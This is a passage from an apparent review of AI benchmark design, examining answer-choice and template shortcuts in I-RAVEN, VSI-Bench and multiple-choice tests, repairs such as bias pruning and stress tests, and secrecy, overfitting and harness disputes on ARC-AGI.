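| What counting common values achieves | Nearly always finds the answer | Helps somewhat | Nothing |
| What remains exploitable | The most common values | The choice with the most close relatives | Which attributes vary, and perhaps which values are typical |

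I-RAVEN protects better against shortcuts that use only the answer choices. RAVEN-FAIR has the minor advantage that its choices are less regular, so a model that works out one attribute of the answer can't always eliminate exactly half of them.

### How I-RAVEN fared with reasoning models

*Can Large Reasoning Models do Analogical Reasoning under Perceptual Uncertainty?* (Camposampiero, Hersche and colleagues, 2025) gave I-RAVEN to two language models trained to reason step by step. The models received the attribute values as text, so they didn't have to recognise any shapes. The paper also tested them on a harder extension, I-RAVEN-X, which has longer rows and a much wider range of values, adds random attributes irrelevant to the answer, and replaces exact values with probabilities to imitate uncertain vision.

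| System | I-RAVEN | I-RAVEN-X with uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's o3-mini | 86.6% | 17.0% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 80.6% | 23.2% |
| ARLC, a system designed to learn rules of this kind | 98.6% | 88.0% |

These results don't suggest that the repair failed. A language model that counts values across I-RAVEN's answer choices gets a tie, as CoPINet did, so the scores above 80% must come mostly from using the grid.

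The drop in scores on I-RAVEN-X points to other limits of the original puzzles, which have rows of three panels, few possible values and no irrelevant attributes. A high score on them is weak evidence that a model can solve harder versions. But as with V-JEPA on IntPhys 2, the drop doesn't prove that the models had used a shortcut, because the new test was also harder. In the follow-up *I-RAVEN-X* (2025), Camposampiero and colleagues found that reasoning models coped better than ordinary language models with longer rows and wider ranges, but still had great difficulty with uncertainty. Both models in the table date from early 2025, and developers have since released much stronger ones.

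Balancing the answer choices also doesn't stop developers from training a model on the test task, because the code that generates the puzzles is public, as it is for IntPhys. A model trained on such puzzles may have memorized the four rules without being able to infer a new one.

### When nobody can list the attributes

Hu, Ma and colleagues could balance RAVEN's answer choices exactly, because a program had generated every attribute. Wrong answers to questions in ordinary language don't come with a list of attributes to balance, and recent attempts to repair them have been less successful.

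*BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) used language models to check 12 multiple-choice benchmarks against 19 rules for writing exam questions. Only TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, often had choices that converged on the right answer, as RAVEN's did. Models could answer 83% of its questions from the choices alone, but Balepur and colleagues count only 6% as shortcuts because in most of the other cases the models could also reconstruct the hidden question. That may be too lenient, since a model that can guess the question might still have picked its answer by noticing what the choices had in common.

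The audit also covers MMLU-Pro, a harder version of a popular knowledge test, for which language models wrote extra wrong answers. Scores fell as intended, but the share of questions with implausible wrong answers rose from 7% to 17%. The share with more than one correct answer also rose, from 10% to 22%, so some of the extra difficulty came from faulty questions.

*Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (Ovcharov, 2026) tested two other repairs on a Ukrainian exam for judges, where each question has four options and chance is 25%. One repair filtered out the questions that Claude Haiku 4.5 could often answer from the options alone. Without seeing the question, Haiku scored 20.4% on the 8,128 that remained, but GPT-5.6 scored 51.5%. Unlike I-RAVEN's tree, which removes a type of cue for every model, filtering removes the cues that one model can find.

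The other repair replaced the wrong options with correct answers to other questions. On 197 questions, Claude Sonnet 4.6's score when shown only the options fell from 38.6% to 16.8%, well below chance. When Ovcharov chose replacements that resembled the question, the right answer became the odd one out. Choosing replacements that resembled the right answer reversed the bias, much as in RAVEN.

Opinions differ on how much a score below chance matters. Advice for exam writers in NCCPA's *Test-Wise Clues to Avoid* (2020), from the US body that certifies physician assistants, accepts options that converge on a wrong answer. Ovcharov considers a score of 16.8% as exploitable as one of 38.6%, since an attacker can do the opposite of what the model does. But an attacker who avoided Sonnet's pick and guessed among the other three options would score only

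(1 − 0.168) / 3 ≈ 27.7%

which is less than three points above chance. The attacker would need to know more, such as which option Sonnet considers least likely, to gain much from the reversed bias. A few misleading questions in a human exam do little harm, but a benchmark whose options all mislead in the same way can make a model look worse than it is.

A more reliable solution is to write options that mean nothing without the question. In the four-choice questions of LEXam, a set of Swiss law exams, each option refers to numbered statements in the question, such as "i and iii". GPT-5.6 and Sonnet 4.6 both scored 22.8% from these options alone. Options in this format could still give away the answer, as RAVEN's did, if the question writer made each wrong option by changing one statement in the right combination, because the numerals in the right answer would then be the most common ones.

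## VSI-Bench: spatial questions answerable without the video

VSI-Bench asks about rooms shown in videos, but the wording of a question can reveal the answer even when no answer options are given. A program that always answers "2" scores 62% on the counting questions.

*Thinking in Space* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) introduced VSI-Bench to test visual-spatial intelligence, the ability to see a space, remember its layout and reason about it. The benchmark has 5,130 questions about 288 videos of real homes, offices, laboratories and factories. The videos come from three public collections of rooms scanned in 3D, with annotations that give each object's position and size.

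A program generates seven of VSI-Bench's eight question types by filling in templates such as "How many {category}(s) are in this room?" and computing the answers from the annotations. These seven types cover counts, object sizes, room sizes, distances, nearest objects, directions and the order in which objects appear. People wrote the questions of the eighth type, which ask for the missing turns in a route.

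Unlike InfLevel and IntPhys, VSI-Bench has no matched sets. Its templates keep the wording of a question constant from room to room, but nothing ensures that the different answers to that question are correct equally often.

Some questions are multiple-choice. For the numerical ones, Yang and colleagues give partial credit:

score = (1/10) × Σ_θ 1[ |ŷ − y| / y < 1 − θ ], for θ = 0.50, 0.55, …, 0.95

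Here ŷ is the model's answer and y is the correct answer. There are ten tolerances, from 50% down to 5%, and an answer earns a tenth of a point for each one that is larger than its relative error. On a sample of 400 questions, people averaged 79%, 33 points more than the best model of 2024.

### Why "2" is such a good answer

Yang and colleagues left out counting questions about objects that appear only once in a room, so the smallest possible answer is 2. *ReVSI* (2026), which rebuilt the benchmark, reports that 53% of the counting answers are 2.

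Partial credit accounts for the rest of the 62%. If a room has three chairs, the answer "2" is off by a third, which is within four of the ten tolerances and earns 0.4 points. If it has four or more, "2" earns nothing. So

0.53 + 0.4 × (share of answers that are 3) ≈ 0.62

and a little under a quarter of the answers must be 3. Two strong models from late 2025, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, scored 57.1% and 45.3% on these questions, less than they would have scored by always answering "2".

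Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Designers Should “Train on the Test Set”*, found regularities in other kinds of question too:

- **Order of appearance:** a clock comes last in all 50 right answers that include one, and a ceiling light comes first in more than 80% of those that include it.
- **Object size:** dishwashers average 90.4 centimetres, with a standard deviation of only 3.4.
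- **Room size:** the answers cluster around 17 square metres.

### Knowledge shortcuts and statistical shortcuts

A model can answer a question about a dishwasher's size without the video if it read about dishwashers during pretraining (its early training on large amounts of general text) or learned the typical answer from questions like those in the benchmark. Brown and colleagues call the first a knowledge-based shortcut and the second a statistical one.

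They looked for knowledge shortcuts by comparing models with larger and smaller language components. On MMMU, a set of university-level questions with images, a larger language component raised scores more than access to the images did. On VSI-Bench, a larger language component added almost nothing to the score without video, while access to the video added a lot. Most of the questions therefore can't be answered from general knowledge. Questions about object size are a partial exception, because the models that Yang and colleagues tested without video did clearly better on them than a program that always gives the most common answer.

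Brown and colleagues count a pattern as a shortcut whenever it makes the video unnecessary, even if the pattern also holds in the real world. Knowledge of such patterns is arguably part of spatial reasoning. Yang and colleagues give the example of a person who knows that a drink can is about 12 centimetres tall and uses this to judge the size of other objects. But that person has to look at the scene to compare the can with the other objects, whereas a model can recite the can's height without the video.

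### Ten thousand practice questions

Yang and colleagues ran a partial-input test. GPT-4o averaged 34.0% with the video and 14.5% without it. Without the video, six of the strongest models generally scored below a program that gives the most common answer to each kind of question. They concluded that the video was essential, but these tests did not measure how well a model could do without it after training on the question templates.

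Brown and colleagues therefore generated 10,000 practice questions using the same procedure as the benchmark, with rooms from the training portions of the same three collections. They fine-tuned LLaVA-Video-7B, an openly available video-language model, on these questions and tested it on VSI-Bench with and without the video.

| LLaVA-Video-7B | With video | Without video | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
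| Before practice | 36.7% | 25.9% | 10.8 |
| After practice | 57.1% | 44.7% | 12.4 |
| Gain | 20.4 | 18.8 | 1.6 |

After practice, the model did better without the video than it had previously done with it.

None of the practice questions came from the test, but the same generator produced both sets, so they shared its regularities. The rule against single objects makes 2 a common answer in both. The size of a bed or a dishwasher also varies little from room to room. The benchmark uses only 65 object labels, so its 565 counting questions have at most 65 different wordings. Each wording appears almost nine times on average, and a model can learn its usual answer from other rooms.

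A contamination check would miss this. It would find no overlap in the videos and overlap in almost all the question texts, because the questions use the same templates, but neither result would show how much a model could gain from the answers. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt call this training on the test task, and here the model mostly learned things that it could use without the video.

A program that always gives the most common answer to each kind of question scores 34.0%. About the first 8 points of the model's gain without video only brought it up to that level, so they required very little learning. The other 11 points required finer patterns, such as the typical size of each object.

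A public training set can undermine a held-out test in the same way. *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan et al., 2026) fine-tuned a small text-only model on the public questions of ReXVQA, a chest X-ray benchmark, with the images removed. On the held-out questions, the model outscored all the leading image-reading models in the comparison and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. Keeping the test answers secret did not prevent this, because the public questions had the same patterns as the held-out ones.

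### Did the trained models stop looking?

As with RAVEN's choices-only scores, the gain without video does not prove that LLaVA-Video used the shortcuts when it had the video. It might have answered some of the same questions correctly by using the video instead.

*ReVSI* offers more direct evidence from other models. It removed every frame showing the object in question from 16-frame videos, so the right count was always zero. It also tried an entirely black video. The table shows how often each participant answered "0".

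| | Object's frames removed | Black video |
|---|---|---|
| People | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 74.0% | 99.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 55.8% | 99.8% |
| VST-7B-SFT (Qwen2.5-VL-7B after spatial training) | 1.1% | 0.4% |
| Cambrian-S-7B (another spatially trained model) | 1.1% | 0.0% |

Before its spatial training, Qwen2.5-VL almost always recognised that a black video contained no chairs or tables. Afterwards, it almost always reported some.

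On ordinary videos, training raised the model's counting score on VSI-Bench from 36.8% to 72.0%, but its score on *ReVSI*'s new counting questions fell slightly, from 36.9% to 35.4%. The improvement was therefore specific to VSI-Bench. If the training questions never had zero as an answer, the model may have learned that zero is not allowed, but this is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because a model that had learned only this might still count visible objects properly.

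However, the training did raise the same model's score on *ReVSI*'s questions about the distance between two objects, from 15.0% to 52.6%. Always giving the most common answer would have scored 40.1%. A single average would hide the difference between this result and the previous one.

### From hypothesis-only baselines to adversarial filtering

Language researchers have long used partial-input tests. In natural language inference, a model reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the first implies the second. In 2018, Gururangan and colleagues and Poliak and colleagues found that classifiers could often answer correctly from the hypothesis alone. Pacchiardi and colleagues describe this work as a forerunner of their own word-count classifiers.

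Question-only baselines showed the same weakness in visual question answering, where models had learned which answers usually go with which questions. One response was VQA-CP, a benchmark whose training and test questions have different answer patterns, so a model that relies on the training patterns does badly.

To repair a benchmark through adversarial filtering, designers train a classifier on partial inputs, discard the items it answers correctly, and repeat the process on the remaining items.

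These baselines usually learn from a benchmark's training set. Brown and colleagues argue that designers should train them on the test set itself, because sampling and human editing can introduce patterns that exist only there.

### The Test-set Stress-Test

Their method, the Test-set Stress-Test, applies cross-validation to the text of the questions:

1. Split the test questions into five parts.
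2. Fine-tune a language model on the questions and answers from four parts, without any images or video.
3. Score it on the fifth part.
4. Rotate until each part has been the fifth once.

Every question thus gets a prediction from a model that did not train on it. The method also scores each question for bias, based on how confidently the model without vision gives the right answer.

The measure of interest is the gain over the same language model's zero-shot score, its score before any of this training. In the revised version of their study, Brown and colleagues report these gains:

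| Benchmark | Material | Gain over zero-shot |
|---|---|---|
| VSI-Bench | Template questions about videos of rooms | 17.9 points |
| CV-Bench | Template questions about objects in images | 13.1 points |
| MMMU | University-level questions written by people | About zero |

The gain on VSI-Bench is close to the 18.8 points that LLaVA-Video gained from the practice questions without using video. The two experiments used different models and training data, so their similar results are good evidence that the regularities are real.

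The exact size of a gain is less certain. The earlier version of the study reported gains of 31.4 points on VSI-Bench, 33.3 on CV-Bench and 8.6 on MMMU. That version used a different language model, which may explain part of the difference from the later results. Fine-tuning also teaches a model to answer in the expected format, so a gain can look too large if the zero-shot model lost points for writing "two chairs" instead of "2".

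The method can also give a model clues that a developer wouldn't have. VSI-Bench has about 18 questions per room, and if these fall into different parts, the model may recognise the room from its combination of objects and use answers it has already seen. On the other hand, Brown and colleagues point out that a more powerful model might find patterns theirs missed.

They also built a faster version from a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees. It uses hand-chosen features, such as the average size of each kind of object in the training parts. On the object-size questions it scored 61.4%, about twice the 29.9% from always giving the most common answer, and nearly all its success came from the average-size feature.

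If a hand-made feature depends on the right answer to the question being scored, a designer who overlooks this will find shortcuts that do not exist. Brown and colleagues identified some features like this for CV-Bench, and the revised study excludes them from its results.

### Why MMMU has a different problem

GPT-4o scored 52.3% on MMMU without the images, so a gain of about zero does not mean that the benchmark requires them. The stress test measures what a model can learn from the *other* questions in the benchmark, and MMMU's university exam questions are so varied that knowing the answers to four-fifths of them teaches little about the rest. GPT-4o could instead draw on its pretraining. Some questions may be answerable from their text, and GPT-4o may have seen others before, since the benchmark is public.

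The repair that Brown and colleagues used for VSI-Bench had little effect on MMMU. When they removed the 100 questions out of 900 that the stress test ranked as most biased, the gap between one model's scores with and without images grew from 6.7 to 7.5 points. When they removed 100 questions at random, 1,000 times over, the gap averaged 6.69 points with a standard deviation of 0.58, so the effect of the targeted removal was hardly distinguishable from chance.

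Designers therefore need the ordinary test without images as well as the stress test. Asadi and colleagues ran the ordinary test on four leading models and six benchmarks, including a harder version of MMMU, and found that the models kept 70% to 80% of their scores on average without images. This ratio somewhat overstates the problem because it includes lucky guesses. A model that scores 50% with the image and 25% by guessing among four options without it would keep half its score.

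Asadi and colleagues found that models scored markedly lower when told that the image was missing and asked to guess than when the prompt was written as if the image were there. A designer who uses only prompts that ask for a guess will underestimate how many questions a model can answer without the image.

### Removing the most predictable questions

Brown and colleagues used the random forest's bias scores to repair VSI-Bench. Their procedure, Iterative Bias Pruning, removes a small batch of the most predictable questions, recalculates the scores for the rest, and repeats this until it reaches a set limit or no question scores above a chosen threshold. Recalculating matters because removing many questions whose answer is "2", for example, could make "3" the best guess.

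The result, VSI-Bench-Debiased, keeps 2,362 of the 5,130 questions, so 54% are gone. The scores of LLaVA-Video after the 10,000 practice questions changed as follows:

| Test set | With video | Without video | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 5,130 questions | 57.1% | 44.7% | 12.4 |
| The 2,362 that remain | 48.7% | 32.0% | 16.7 |

The score without video fell by 12.7 points and the score with video by 8.4.

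Neither the smaller size of the test nor its new mix of questions can explain the increase to 16.7 points. Brown and colleagues removed 54% of the questions at random ten times, and the difference stayed at 12.4 points, with a standard deviation of 0.6. It was again 12.4 when they removed questions at random but matched the number taken from each question type.

Much of the improvement also depended on human judgement. The published set was a pilot, for which the researchers tailored the removal to each type of question. When they automated the procedure and removed the same number from each type, the difference grew only to 14.5 or 14.7 points, about half the pilot's improvement. A simpler automated version, which ranked all multiple-choice questions together and all numerical ones together, removed 1,000 questions without changing the difference.

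### What the smaller test can still measure

The pilot removed 86% of the medium-difficulty questions about direction but only 2% of the easy ones, which ask only whether an object is to the left or right of another. The easy questions therefore grew from 4% of the test to 9%. A model's overall score can change just because the mix has changed, so comparing scores between the two versions is misleading. Only 54 medium-difficulty direction questions remain, so a guesser's score on them has a standard error of about six points.

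Which questions are removed also depends on the method used to find them. The language model picked 200 questions and the random forest picked 1,000, but only 68 were in both sets. Random picks would have shared about 39. Swapping one language model for another changed about 40% of the 1,000 highest-ranked questions. Brown and colleagues conclude that there is no single correct set to remove. Ovcharov's filtered law exam likewise depended on the model that did the filtering.

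The repair had little effect on some models. This table shows the difference between scores with and without video:

| Model | All questions | Remaining questions | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cambrian-S | 19.2 | 26.0 | +6.8 |
| LLaVA-Video-7B after practice | 12.4 | 16.7 | +4.3 |
| InternVL3-9B | 11.1 | 13.2 | +2.2 |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 12.4 | 13.3 | +0.9 |
| LLaVA-Video-7B before practice | 11.2 | 11.6 | +0.5 |
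| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 9.0 | 8.5 | −0.5 |

This pattern is mostly reassuring. The repair had the largest effect on the models that scored highest without video, including the one that had definitely been trained on the templates. It had less effect on models that had never learned the shortcuts.

However, some shortcuts remain. On the reduced test, the practice questions still raised LLaVA-Video's score by 11.7 points without video and 17.4 points with video. A gain on VSI-Bench-Debiased is therefore weak evidence of better spatial reasoning unless the researchers also report the gain without video.

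*SIMS-V* (2025) describes a practice set for VSI-Bench, made of simulator videos, that raised LLaVA-Video's score on the reduced test by 7.7 points. It concludes that the training produced "genuine visual reasoning", but the same model gained more than that without video from Brown and colleagues' practice questions. The conclusion could still be right, because simulated rooms may share fewer regularities with the test. Testing the trained model without video would help to settle the question.

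*Ouroboros-Spatial* (2026) draws a similar conclusion because its two models scored only 6.3 points lower on the reduced test than on the full one. LLaVA-Video lost 5.4 points even before it was trained on similar questions, so a drop of that size is not suspicious. But a small drop doesn't rule out the use of shortcuts that remain in the reduced test.

### Rebuilding, reweighting or pairing the questions

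VSI-Bench also has many wrong answers, which removing questions cannot correct. The original annotations sometimes miss objects that are clearly visible in the video. *ReVSI* therefore re-annotated 381 rooms by hand and wrote new questions. It brought back objects that appear only once, added questions about the combined number of two kinds of object, and dropped objects with nearly fixed sizes, such as beds.

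On the new counting questions, Gemini 3 Pro's score rose from 45.3% to 60.1%, while Qwen3-VL-32B, an openly available model, fell from 74.0% to 46.9%. The old test had ranked them in the wrong order. Recent papers such as *SpatialSpeak* (2026) and *From Reasoning Failures to Composable Video Spatial Intelligence* (2026) use *ReVSI* as their main test. *ReVSI*'s counting questions are still fairly predictable, though, since always giving the most common answer scores 52.2%.

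*Hidden Sensitivity in Spatial Reasoning Evaluation* proposes keeping all of VSI-Bench's questions but weighting them differently, so that common answers and object types no longer dominate the score. The new weights change the ranking of models considerably. However, they also make rare combinations of object and answer count for more, so a few unusual rooms could have a large effect on the score.

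A matched set would address the problem more directly. Because the templates repeat the same wording, a designer could pair a room with two chairs and a room with three, ask "How many chair(s) are in this room?" about both, and give credit only if both answers are exactly right. As in Minimal Video Pairs, a model that gave the question's usual answer both times would get no pairs right, however much it had been trained on such questions.

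Even with pairing, a model could use the video only to recognise the type of room and then give the usual number of chairs for an office or a bedroom. To prevent this, the designer would need to pair rooms of the same type. Most of the multiple-choice questions would also be difficult to pair because they name several objects at once, and few other rooms contain the same combination.

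## ARC-AGI: secret puzzles and models trained on similar ones

Practice questions raised scores on VSI-Bench because the benchmark uses the same few kinds of question for every room. Models have also done better on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, after training on similar ones, even though each puzzle has a different rule and the organisers keep secret the puzzles that count towards official scores.

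The AI researcher François Chollet published the first version of ARC-AGI in 2019 to measure how efficiently a system learns new skills and solves problems for which it was "neither explicitly designed nor trained". The ARC Prize Foundation, which he co-founded, now runs the benchmark and an annual contest on Kaggle, a website for machine-learning competitions.

### A different rule for every puzzle

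In the format described in *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026), a puzzle begins with two or more examples, typically three. Each example is a pair of coloured grids, one before and one after a change. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid, with two attempts to draw the correct result. In a made-up puzzle, for instance, the first grid of each pair might contain several shapes and the second only the largest.

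A model has almost no chance of solving an ARC-AGI puzzle by guessing, because each cell in the answer grid takes one of ten values. Even a three-by-three grid can be filled in a billion ways, and most grids are larger. Unlike RAVEN, ARC-AGI has no answer choices that could give the answer away.

ARC-AGI also has no matched sets. It guards against shortcuts mainly through novelty, since people write every puzzle by hand and give each one its own logic. According to Chollet and colleagues, it "should not be possible to prepare for any of the tasks in advance". A solver needs only what psychologists call core knowledge, such as the idea of an object, simple geometry and small whole numbers, which children usually have by the age of four. For the second version, ARC-AGI-2, the organisers gave each puzzle to between two and ten members of the public and kept only puzzles that at least two of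 them solved. Every puzzle is therefore solvable, but one person might not solve them all.

InfLevel's designers forbid training because they want to know what a model already understands. ARC-AGI tests learning, so contestants may train on the public puzzles, make more of their own, and keep changing a model's weights during the test. One way to do this is test-time training, in which a system trains briefly on the examples in the puzzle it is about to solve. This method produced the winning entries in 2024 and 2025.

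CompressARC, a small network, starts from random weights for each puzzle, trains on that puzzle alone, and solves 20% of the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation set. Tuned training data cannot explain this score, although its designers' choice of architecture may have helped. On ARC-AGI-2, CompressARC solves only 4%.

Systems that also learn from other puzzles do better. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde describes a small network that trains from scratch for an hour and a half on the public training puzzles and the examples in the evaluation puzzles. Although the individual rules in the evaluation puzzles may be new, Vakde notes that every concept in them also occurs in the training set.

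### Who can see which puzzles

ARC-AGI-2 came out in 2025 with the same format and more complex puzzles. It has three main sets:

| Set | Puzzles | Who can see them | What could still raise a score unfairly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public training | 400 | Everyone | Memorised answers; the set is for practice, not official scores |
| Semi-private | 120 | ARC Prize, and companies whose models it tests | A company keeping the puzzles; training on similar ones |
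| Private | 120 | ARC Prize | Training on similar puzzles |

The semi-private set exists because commercial models run on their providers' computers, so ARC Prize has to send the puzzles to the provider to test a model. If the provider keeps the prompts, the puzzles could end up in a later model's training data, even if nobody intends it. The prompts don't include the correct answers, but a person could work them out by hand. Chollet and colleagues therefore say that the set carries some risk of leakage.

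An organiser could refuse to test any model whose provider keeps prompts. That would protect the puzzles but leave some of the strongest models without an official score. Otherwise, the organiser has to accept a provider's promise to delete the prompts, which outsiders cannot check.

The private set avoids this problem because contestants upload their systems to Kaggle, which runs them on its own machines without internet access. This rules out commercial models, whose owners do not hand over the weights, so the models most people use are never tested on the most secure puzzles.

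The private set also protects against repeated attempts. During the contest, entrants see their scores on the semi-private puzzles and can adjust their systems to raise them. As on IntPhys, an entrant who submits many times can gain a few points by luck, so the private set decides the final ranking.

### What OpenAI disclosed about o3

The first big success on ARC-AGI came from a model trained on its puzzles. OpenAI's GPT-4o had scored 5% on the first version. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports that in December 2024 a preview of OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% on 100 semi-private puzzles, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computation.

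OpenAI said it had trained this version of o3 on 75% of the public training set, or about 300 puzzles, and gave no further details. The rules allowed this, but no one could tell how much it had helped. ARC Prize had not tested a version of o3 that wasn't trained on the puzzles, and the o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 was a different model.

On the public evaluation puzzles, which are separate from the training set, o3 scored 82.8% and 91.5%, seven and four points higher than on the semi-private ones. With only 100 semi-private puzzles, the seven-point gap has a standard error of about 4.7 points, so there is little sign that o3 had memorised published answers. This comparison cannot measure the effect of training on similar puzzles, because such training would raise both scores.

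A high score on the first version also doesn't prove unusual flexibility. ARC Prize reports that years earlier, up to half of the puzzles had been solved by brute-force search, which tries combinations of simple grid operations until one fits the examples. By late 2024, a large group of inexpensive contest entries could together solve 81% of the private set.

### Practice puzzles and hand-written patterns

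The team NVARC won the 2025 contest, which used ARC-AGI-2, by solving 24.03% of the private puzzles. NVARC improved on a winning method from the year before by training on many computer-generated puzzles. The next two teams scored 16.53% and 12.64%.

Generated puzzles resemble the practice questions for VSI-Bench, but they cannot help in quite the same way. LLaVA-Video learned to answer questions about rooms without the video, whereas no one can solve an ARC-AGI puzzle without the examples, because nothing else indicates the rule. Practice can instead give a system a stock of familiar rules to try. The system may then recognise which rule fits the examples rather than work out a new one, and either method gives the same correct grid.

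People can supply such a stock themselves. Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* describes AlexNot, a program with no neural network. AlexNot uses hand-written detectors to find features such as objects, and it searches for a short program that reproduces the examples. It solves 13.33% of the public evaluation puzzles in ARC-AGI-2, using about 30 seconds of ordinary computing time per puzzle.

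That score is close to the third-place score in the 2025 contest, although the contest used secret puzzles and AlexNot was scored on puzzles that any programmer can study. When Case and Danger combined AlexNot with NVARC's system, the combination scored 31.53% on the Kaggle leaderboard. The hand-written patterns apparently cover some puzzles that NVARC's training did not.

### A colour code that no one had mentioned

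In their report on the 2025 contest, Chollet and colleagues concluded that keeping the test puzzles secret was no longer enough to prevent overfitting. A secret test exposes ordinary overfitting, in which a system memorises its training examples and fails on new ones. But models that reason step by step can also solve new problems that differ somewhat from those they have seen, provided they know the general domain well. If the secret puzzles closely resemble the public ones, a model trained on enough public puzzles can do well on both. They call this knowledge-dependent overfitting.

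The evidence came from a test of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. ARC Prize gave the model the grids as arrays of digits, and the prompt mentioned neither ARC-AGI nor colours. The model's reasoning referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, the colours ARC-AGI uses for those digits.

This is strong evidence that Gemini's training data included ARC-AGI material, but not that it included any secret puzzles, since anyone can look up the colours. It also doesn't establish that this knowledge raised Gemini's score. Knowing that 3 is green doesn't help a model find the largest shape, though a model that has learned the colours has probably learned some common rules too.

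ARC Prize said in December 2025 that it believes such overfitting affects the first two versions of ARC-AGI, "either incidentally or intentionally, we cannot tell". Chollet and colleagues also admit that they cannot say how much the overfitting helps.

A designer could measure part of the effect by swapping digits throughout a puzzle, such as by writing 8 for every 3 and 3 for every 8. The rule would usually stay the same, so a lower score on the recoded puzzles would suggest that the model relies on the familiar code. An equal score would be less informative, because the model might recognise a familiar rule whatever its colours.

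### ARC-AGI-3: games without instructions

The organisers responded by changing the format. ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (March 2026) introduced hundreds of turn-based games, all made by human designers. Each game comes with no stated rules or goal. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells, has up to seven actions, and must experiment to learn what the actions do and how to finish each level.

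The score depends on how many actions a player needs. *Memento 3* (2026) gives the formula for one level, where h is the number of actions in the human baseline and a is the model's number:

level score = min{1.15, (h/a)²}

An unfinished level scores zero. If the baseline is 20 actions, a model that takes 40 gets (20/40)² = 25%, and one that takes 200 gets 1%. Later levels count for more than earlier ones. To score 100% overall, a model must finish every level of every game in no more actions than the baseline.

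That baseline is demanding. OpenAI estimates from the published game records that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games, so a model that scores 40% is not far behind the average tester.

In ARC-AGI-2, public puzzles outnumbered private ones by roughly ten to one. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the technical paper on the new benchmark, reports that the organisers reversed this balance, which is the most important change for secrecy. The 25 public games only demonstrate the format, and the organisers deliberately left out many of the mechanics in the secret games. The secret games are also harder and "intentionally out-of-distribution relative to the public set", so practising on the public ones should help less.

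This addresses the similarity that made knowledge-dependent overfitting possible. ARC Prize goes further and says ARC-AGI-3 "can't be memorized" because its games are hidden. That is true of the games themselves, but a developer can still build hundreds of other grid games that come without instructions and train a model to explore them. Some general habits, such as trying each action once, would carry over to the hidden ones.

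The new division also makes public scores a poor guide. In July 2026, Zeng, Wang and colleagues, in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, reported 98.98% on the public games with two Claude models and 95.35% with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The same Sol model had scored 13.33% on these games in ARC Prize's own test. The difference came from a harness, the software around a model that supplies its prompts, memory and tools. Theirs, called Schema, has the model do the following:

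1. Decide which parts of the grid are objects and what can change about them.
2. Write the game's rules as a computer program.
3. Compare the program's predictions with what has happened in the game so far, and correct it.
4. Plan the next moves by running the program.

Zeng and colleagues did not change the models' weights, but for every game that scored below 80, they ran a second attempt with a stronger model or setting and kept the better result. That inflates the average, but it cannot account for a gain of more than 80 points. The result doesn't show whether Schema would do as well on unfamiliar games, since developers can play the public ones as often as they like.

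For this reason, *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) lists contest results separately from results on the public games. Contest entries play hidden games offline, with one graphics processor and a nine-hour limit. Systems on the public games have no time limit and can use commercial models over the internet.

### One model, two harnesses

The harness makes a large difference even on the secret games. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from September 2026, gives Astra's results on the semi-private set with two harnesses. The Standard harness lets a model carry forward notes that it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condenses long histories. The cost of each full run is in brackets.

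| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6% ($48,090) | 98.4% ($19,285) |
| High | 54.8% ($40,705) | 99.9% ($18,817) |
| Extra high | 59.3% ($37,317) | 98.4% ($18,147) |
| Maximum | 62.7% ($26,098) | 98.6% ($17,332) |

The best scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, come from different effort settings. When the settings match, the gap ranges from 36 points at maximum effort to 60 at medium. More reasoning per move evidently makes up for some of the lost memory.

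Because the formula squares the ratio of actions, the difference in actions may be smaller than the difference in scores. If Astra had finished every level with the same efficiency, a score of 62.7% would mean it took about 26% more actions than the baseline (1/√0.627 ≈ 1.26). The score probably also reflects some unfinished levels.

OpenAI had already argued in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), that ARC Prize's harness concealed what OpenAI's models could do. According to OpenAI, the harness discarded the model's private reasoning after each action, keeping only the moves and brief notes. It also dropped the oldest part of the record once the record exceeded 175,000 characters. A grid of 64 by 64 cells takes at least 4,096 characters, so the model could see at most about 42 past screens.

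When OpenAI changed both settings and reran GPT-5.6 Sol on the public games, the score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote only a sixth as much text. Neither setting contains any information about the games, so changing them is different from tuning a system for the test. V-JEPA had a similar problem on InfLevel, where it could not remember whether the cup had a bottom.

### What should stay the same

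ARC Prize and OpenAI disagree about what makes a comparison fair. According to OpenAI's summary of ARC Prize's view, a simple harness without tools makes a model's weaknesses easier to see and puts every model in the same position. If each company supplied its own software, a higher score might come from better software rather than a better model.

Another argument for the simple harness is that memory is one of the abilities Chollet and colleagues designed ARC-AGI-3 to test. A model that has to write its own notes must decide what is worth remembering, which it doesn't have to do if the harness preserves everything.

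OpenAI replies that it trains its models to keep their reasoning and that its products let them do so. A harness that deletes the reasoning tests a model under conditions it wasn't trained for and in which almost nobody uses it. On this view, using the same harness for every model doesn't make the conditions equal, because some models depend more than others on the reasoning it deletes.

Later scores support OpenAI on that last point. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports these results on ARC-AGI-3:

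| Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

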